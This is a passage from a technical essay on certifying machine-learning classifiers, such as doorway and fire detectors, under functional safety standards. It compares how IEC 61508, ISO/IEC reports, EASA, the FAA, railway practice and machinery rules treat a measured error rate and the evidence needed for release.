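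Field monitoring can replace some of this guesswork, but counting errors works only when they are fairly frequent. If the doorway detector's error rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%, an operator who checked its answers would notice within a day or two. If a much better detector's error rate rose from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, the line would still have only one error every 27 years on average. When errors are this rare, monitoring the inputs is more practical. Software can estimate what share of images are backlit without knowing whether the detector classified them correctly, and a week of departures provides enough images to detect a rise from 1% to 20%.

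The railway could also exclude backlit images from the detector's operational design domain (ODD). The train's position, its heading and the time of day determine where the sun is, so a simple conventional program could signal when staff should check the doorway themselves. The detector's error rate on the remaining images would be about 0.01% on both lines, however sunny each line was, as long as those images were otherwise similar. But staff on the new line would have to check one departure in five.

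Zhao and colleagues describe such restrictions as a way to put a system into service before the evidence for it is complete, and to relax the limits as confidence grows. The detector could keep running in the background while staff did the checking. This would give the railway 200 backlit images a day on the sunnier line, or 30,000 in five months, though all from one season.

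## What each classification permits in certification

An assessor who adopts one of the three positions on misclassifications also commits to a view of what counts as evidence. No standard sets out these consequences side by side, but they follow from the definitions:

| Question | Systematic failure | Quasi-random treatment | Insufficient performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the classifier's error rate enter the fault tree? | No, only the failure rate of its hardware | Yes, for a stated operational profile | Not as a component failure; developers compare it with a separate acceptance criterion |
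| Does redundancy earn credit? | Yes, as a defence against design faults, but nobody multiplies error rates | Yes, as far as the measured rate of joint errors supports it | Yes, if different conditions trigger the two components' errors |
| What evidence allows release? | Records of disciplined development at the required level | A statistical test on inputs that represent real use | A search for triggering conditions and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
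| What must follow an error in the field? | Finding the cause and changing the design or procedures | Counting the error and checking that the rate and profile still hold | Identifying the triggering condition and reassessing the risk |
| What must a retrained model prove again? | Everything that the change could have affected | Its error rate, on new test data | Its behaviour under known triggering conditions, and the remaining risk |

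Engineers can combine the positions. For example, Pai describes the errors of his runway sign detector as insufficient performance but still enters their probability in a fault tree.

### A fire detector under the three positions

Suppose a warehouse has a camera and a static classifier that recognises fire and shuts off the gas. Fires break out less than once a year, so the low-demand targets apply. The camera, processor and valve together have a pfd of 0.004, and tests on representative recordings show that the classifier misses 2% of fires.

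An engineer who treats the misses as systematic leaves them out of the fault tree and calculates a probability of failure on demand of 0.004, which is SIL 2. An engineer who gives them a probability calculates 0.024, which is only SIL 1. Under the third position, the fault tree again gives 0.004, and the developer compares the 2% miss rate with a separate limit.

Leaving out the error rate therefore makes the result look better. A strict assessor would accept SIL 2 on that basis only if the developers could also show that they built the model with the rigour SIL 2 requires. The main danger is that a developer will be inconsistent, omitting the error rate because the errors are systematic and then skipping many of the prescribed methods because they don't suit machine learning.

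Suppose the warehouse adds a second classifier from another supplier, running on the same camera and processor, and the gas stays on only if both miss the fire. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.0004, which brings the total to 0.0044, or SIL 2. If tests show that both classifiers miss the same 1% of fires, the total is 0.014, which is still SIL 1. An assessor who holds the systematic view would use neither figure, but might accept less rigour for each classifier, much as ISO 26262 lets developers split a requirement between independent elements. Under the third position, a heat sensor would earn more credit than another classifier, because smoke that hides the flames from the camera doesn't stop the sensor from getting hot.

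The evidence for release differs just as much. Under the systematic view, the developers show how they specified the data, checked the labels, controlled the training and tested the result. But some of the usual tests become uninformative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage. For conventional software, that figure means the tests have run every part of the code. Under the quasi-random treatment, the central evidence is the miss rate on a representative sample of fires. Under the third position, the developers look for conditions that cause misses, such as thick smoke or a low sun on a metal door, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

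If the classifier then misses a real fire, the systematic view requires the supplier to look for the cause, and every other warehouse with the same version has the same fault. Under the quasi-random treatment, two misses in 100 fires across all customers would not be surprising, and the supplier has no duty to repair anything because of the rate alone. Under the third position, the supplier looks for the condition that triggered the miss. The supplier may only need to check how often that condition occurs if the developers had already analysed it, but must reopen the risk assessment if it is new.

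Retraining requires substantial further testing or verification under all three positions. ISO/IEC note in their technical report that training examples added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against another. An assessor who holds the systematic view will therefore usually want the whole model verified again. Under the quasi-random treatment, the supplier needs to estimate a new error rate from test data that it didn't use to choose the repairs. Under the third position, the supplier repeats the tests in smoke and low sun and checks for conditions that cause problems only for the new version.

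### General industry: one entry on AI and a technical report

The software part of IEC 61508 has one entry on AI, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in its table of techniques for software architecture. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it doesn't directly address a classifier that performs the safety function itself, though it gives little support for using one. According to ISO/IEC, the entry is under review for future editions.

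The same part of the standard offers more support to a developer with a measured error rate, because its testing techniques include probabilistic testing. ISO/IEC consider probabilistic testing applicable to AI if the developers define a target probability, the test set for measuring it, and a systematic specification of the test set's contents. IEC 61508 therefore already allows for a measured error rate in its software techniques, but not in the hardware calculation.

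The technical report adds a scheme for deciding when developers can use AI at all. It combines the three classes of AI component, which depend on whether existing or additional methods can make the component safe enough, with usage levels that depend on what the component does:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | The classifier shuts off the gas |
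| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without making decisions automatically | It diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development, with or without automatic decisions | It suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | It warns staff early, so that the conventional fire protection has to act less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | It counts pallets on a separate computer |

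Developers of Class I components can follow existing standards at every level. Class II components need extra requirements at levels A to C. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no sufficient methods at those levels when they published their report in 2024. Components of any class can be used at level D, the only level at which ISO/IEC allow a model to keep learning while in use.

The boundary between Class II and Class III therefore matters more than any single error rate, since a deep learning model could belong to either class. Two assessors with the same test results for the same fire classifier could disagree about its class. ISO/IEC call the scheme an example, so neither assessor could cite it as a rule to settle the disagreement.

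The supplier can avoid much of the dispute by changing the design. ISO/IEC describe a conventional supervisor that lets an AI component act only within safe limits, and a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem. They warn that if the limits are too tight, the component behaves like the supervisor, which removes the benefit of using AI. For the warehouse, a conventional heat detector could perform the safety function while the classifier only gives an earlier warning, which moves the classifier from level A1 to level C.

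### How ISO/IEC extend hardware statistics to AI

ISO/IEC explain that the outputs of deterministic models can seem probabilistic because the environment is so complex. Nobody can check that a model reacts properly to every state of a changing environment. ISO/IEC regard this as a new type of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments don't cover.

Their suggestion is to extend the statistical assumptions that engineers already make about random hardware failures and about software that is "proven in use". They call this approach relatively novel. In a later clause they outline how it would work:

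1. Analyse the model and state the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Treat it as an ordinary mathematical model, but one with probabilistic behaviour.
3. Measure its errors on test data that are sufficiently similar to the data it will meet in use.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error.

This is effectively the quasi-random treatment, though ISO/IEC don't call it that. They warn that the procedure gives "no hard upper bound for error rate". A hard bound is a limit that the fire classifier's error rate provably can't exceed. A confidence interval doesn't guarantee such a limit, and it no longer applies if the warehouse starts to store goods that burn differently from those in the tests.

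ISO/IEC also recommend adding more examples of rare events with serious consequences, so that their share of the data reflects their risk as well as their frequency. This helps expose dangerous errors, but testers then have to reweight the results before using them to estimate a pfd, as they would after adding extra backlit images to the doorway detector's tests.

ISO/IEC are more definite about monitoring systems in service. When nobody can prove that a core function is correct, they derive acceptable failure rates from the goals for the whole system, then use those rates and the required confidence to set the size of the test set. An assessor who considers misclassifications strictly systematic would not accept going this far. ISO/IEC say that developers can consider such statistics when justifying both Class II and Class III components, but also that ISO/IEC know of no sufficient methods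 for Class III. The two statements are compatible only if the statistics support a safety argument without completing it.

They are similarly cautious about redundancy. They suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensor types, and they expect a developer who relies on redundant networks to show that no common cause makes the networks fail together. They also list running the same computation three times and voting on the result, which protects against a flipped bit but not against a static classifier's misclassifications.

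The flipped bit belongs in the fault tree under all three positions. ISO/IEC cite research showing that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to flipped bits, and suggest altering individual parameters to find what fraction of hardware faults leads to a safe result. An engineer can use that fraction to refine the hardware failure rate of 0.004 without deciding whether misclassifications are random or systematic.

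### The successor to the technical report

A technical report only gives information, so an assessor can't require anyone to comply with it. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Its subjects include AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

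The project has moved slowly. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements in May 2024, and voting on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. A committee draft can still change before publication. The published scope doesn't state whether a measured error rate can count towards a SIL target, so a supplier who needs an answer now has to agree on one with the assessor.

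### Why aircraft software has an assurance level but no failure rate

Aviation regulators have long assessed software without estimating its probability of failure. They require developers to give each item a development assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic to E for items whose failure has no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorously developers must specify, review and test the item.

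The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning why safety engineers don't quantify the reliability of software. They assume that only hardware fails at random. If developers follow recognised methods throughout, regulators accept with adequate confidence that the software has few enough errors that could cause failures. Engineers also assume that a development error could disable several systems at once, and they design the aircraft's architecture to guard against this. The probability calculation for a digital function therefore usually includes only the reliability of its inputs and of the hardware that runs the code.

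This is the systematic view applied consistently. It leaves no place for the error rate of a trained model, yet EASA doesn't extend it to machine learning unchanged. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects the model's performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how probable each failure mode is. Its example procedure works roughly as follows for a detector that warns of vehicles on a runway:

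1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the model and of the conventional processing around it.
2. List the ways it can fail, such as missing a vehicle or raising a false alarm.
3. Choose metrics for these failures and set the thresholds that the safety objectives require.
4. Translate the metrics into probabilities. Suppose the model misses 0.8% of the vehicles in the data used to build it.
5. Add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between errors on those data and errors on new data. If the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points, the estimate becomes 1.2%.
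6. Work out how the conventional processing changes this probability, for example by combining several images.
7. Look for parts of the operational design domain (ODD) where errors are unusually frequent, such as dusk, and add safeguards or restrictions there.
8. Derive the safety requirements from the results.

EASA warns that the errors in this calculation are averages, which is one reason for the search in step 7. Step 6 can also go wrong because misses on successive images of one scene tend to occur together. EASA acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

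EASA argues that uncertainty does not rule out using such estimates for aircraft, because failure data for hardware components are also often too imprecise for accurate calculations. Existing guidance requires engineers to allow for this uncertainty without compromising safety, and EASA applies the same principle to machine learning. The comparison is only partly fair. An engineer usually knows which component and environment an imprecise hardware failure rate describes, but a model's error rate may be wrong because the test data left out a condition that nobody thought of.

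EASA deals with that problem by dividing uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few training images taken at dusk, and developers can reduce it with better data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it always remains. EASA handles epistemic uncertainty through "learning assurance", which applies the discipline of software development to data and training. For aleatory uncertainty, EASA requires developers to minimise it as far as practicable and to allow for the rest in any calculation. The division resembles the one between systematic and random failures, but it applies to the sources of error, so a single missed vehicle can involve both kinds of uncertainty.

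### Limits that a good error rate doesn't lift

A low measured error rate doesn't reduce these development requirements. EASA will initially accept machine learning only in applications where none of the items in the trained component needs level A or B. It also doesn't allow developers to assign a lower level to an item within that component. Even a detector that performed very well in tests would have to wait to be accepted at level B, because EASA has too little operating experience and no agreed methods for some of the hardest objectives.

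When developers duplicate a function to improve reliability, EASA asks them to take particular care to confirm that reliability improves as expected, for example by checking that the errors are uncorrelated.

After approval, the developers must keep checking the estimate. EASA wants them to decide in advance which data to record, which values would cause concern and how often to evaluate them. They can then update the original safety assessment with data from service. If a runway detector's estimate of 1.2% was based on 5% of flights landing at dusk, the airline's records would show whether that was still true.

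The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe one in which Collins replaced a computationally intensive algorithm with a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. Collins chose a function at level D, where failures have only minor effects, and the pilots decide whether to follow the recommendation. Collins documented the network and its operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. The network still had to meet all the usual requirements.

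The two regulators emphasise different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants requirements for the finished model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. The FAA is concerned that a forthcoming industry standard focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the model they deploy. This moves American practice closer to measuring the finished model, though the example Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is at a level where an error matters little.

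### Newer aviation proposals

The forthcoming standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give both regulators a common process. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, presented plans to publish it in June 2026. They opened the draft to comments that same month, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, which still lists the standard as a draft and gives June 2027 as the due date for supporting information. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first release will cover only levels C and D because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B.

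EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. It published a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that, as of September, EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds advanced automation and techniques such as reinforcement learning. These additions make the classification harder because they include operations with no human user present to catch a wrong answer. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) repeated that using AI must not lower safety expectations and that evidence of its performance must be clearly linked to the safety assessment. A developer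 who wants to use a model in an aircraft therefore still has to negotiate the details project by project.

### Railways and the comparison with existing practice

Railway engineers can also judge a new system against the one it replaces. A principle from French railways called GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon") requires the new system to be at least as good overall, and ISO/IEC include it among their general criteria for acceptable risk.

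Suppose platform staff overlook 2% of obstructed doorways and the doorway detector overlooks 1.5%. The detector passes the comparison, which requires an estimate of how often it misclassifies. An engineer who insists that the errors are purely systematic and have no rate can't make the comparison. The word "overall" also allows the detector to be worse than the staff when the sun is behind the doorway, if it is sufficiently better at other times. An assessor could reasonably ask for a separate comparison on backlit platforms.

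Braband and Schäbe's idea of giving AI a share of the permitted failure probability would fit this approach, but it is a proposal from two railway safety specialists, not a rule. Their alternative, in which a simpler conventional system checks the AI's decisions, is easier to accept because the conventional system can meet the SIL requirement. On the train, this would mean relying on the pressure-sensitive door edge for the safety function and using the camera to reduce how often the edge has to act.

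### Machinery that has to detect people

The more precisely a standard defines a person for a sensor, the fewer errors fall into the category of insufficient performance. ISO/IEC contrast person detection in factories with the requirement to detect every pedestrian on a road, where nobody can list all the ways a pedestrian might look. For factories, IEC 61496, a standard for protective sensors on machines, breaks the task into smaller functions that engineers can trace. For example, a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply this requirement whether or not the software uses AI, and a detector that violates it has failed in the ordinary sense.

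Testing a person detector for a robot cell already involves both kinds of evidence. ISO/IEC suggest that engineers test the stopping function on site several times and check that it stays within fixed limits. They suggest testing person detection on a large database, sized according to the target failure rate and the required confidence. The stopping distance and the miss rate then both contribute to the same safety argument.

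The result can become invalid even if the images don't change. ISO/IEC describe a model that uses distance measurements from a sensor to judge how close an operator can safely get to a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, the correct answer for the same measurement may change. In the pfd formula, this changes *e*, which records whether an answer is wrong, whereas moving the machine to a different hall would change the probabilities *w*. An assessor therefore has reason to ask about changes to the machine as well as to the model.

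European law has become less settled on this point. The EU Council gave final approval to simpler AI rules in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the package removes machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

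In one example of the risk, a forklift truck's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so an investigator can't tell a broken sensor from a misclassification, let alone choose between the three positions. Saving the images and the model's outputs would be useful under any of them.

### What an assessor can still refuse

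EASA and ISO/IEC both combine disciplined development with a measured error rate, and the car industry's ISO 21448 does something similar for insufficient performance. None of them accepts a measured error rate as a substitute for the development work, so a supplier who brings only a test report can expect a refusal, even if the error rate is very low.

A supplier with complete development records but no estimate of the error rate could still satisfy an assessor who follows IEC 61508 literally, since the standard doesn't require a failure rate for software. But an assessor who follows EASA's approach would reject this evidence whenever the safety assessment is quantitative, because the calculation would omit a failure mode that the developers know about.

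Assessors can also reject the number itself, even if they find no error in the statistics. For example, if the supplier of the fire classifier measured the 2% miss rate on fires in its own clean, well-lit laboratory, assessors can reject it unless the supplier shows that fires in warehouses look similar.

A change of computer can also be grounds for refusal. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance, the hardware and software that run the model must stay consistent with what the developers validated. If anything changes, the developers must analyze which objectives they have to meet again, and the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically. If the supplier moves the fire classifier to a cheaper processor, rounding could alter some answers even if the parameters are identical. The supplier would have to show that the new processor preserves the model's performance before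 relying on the old 2% figure.
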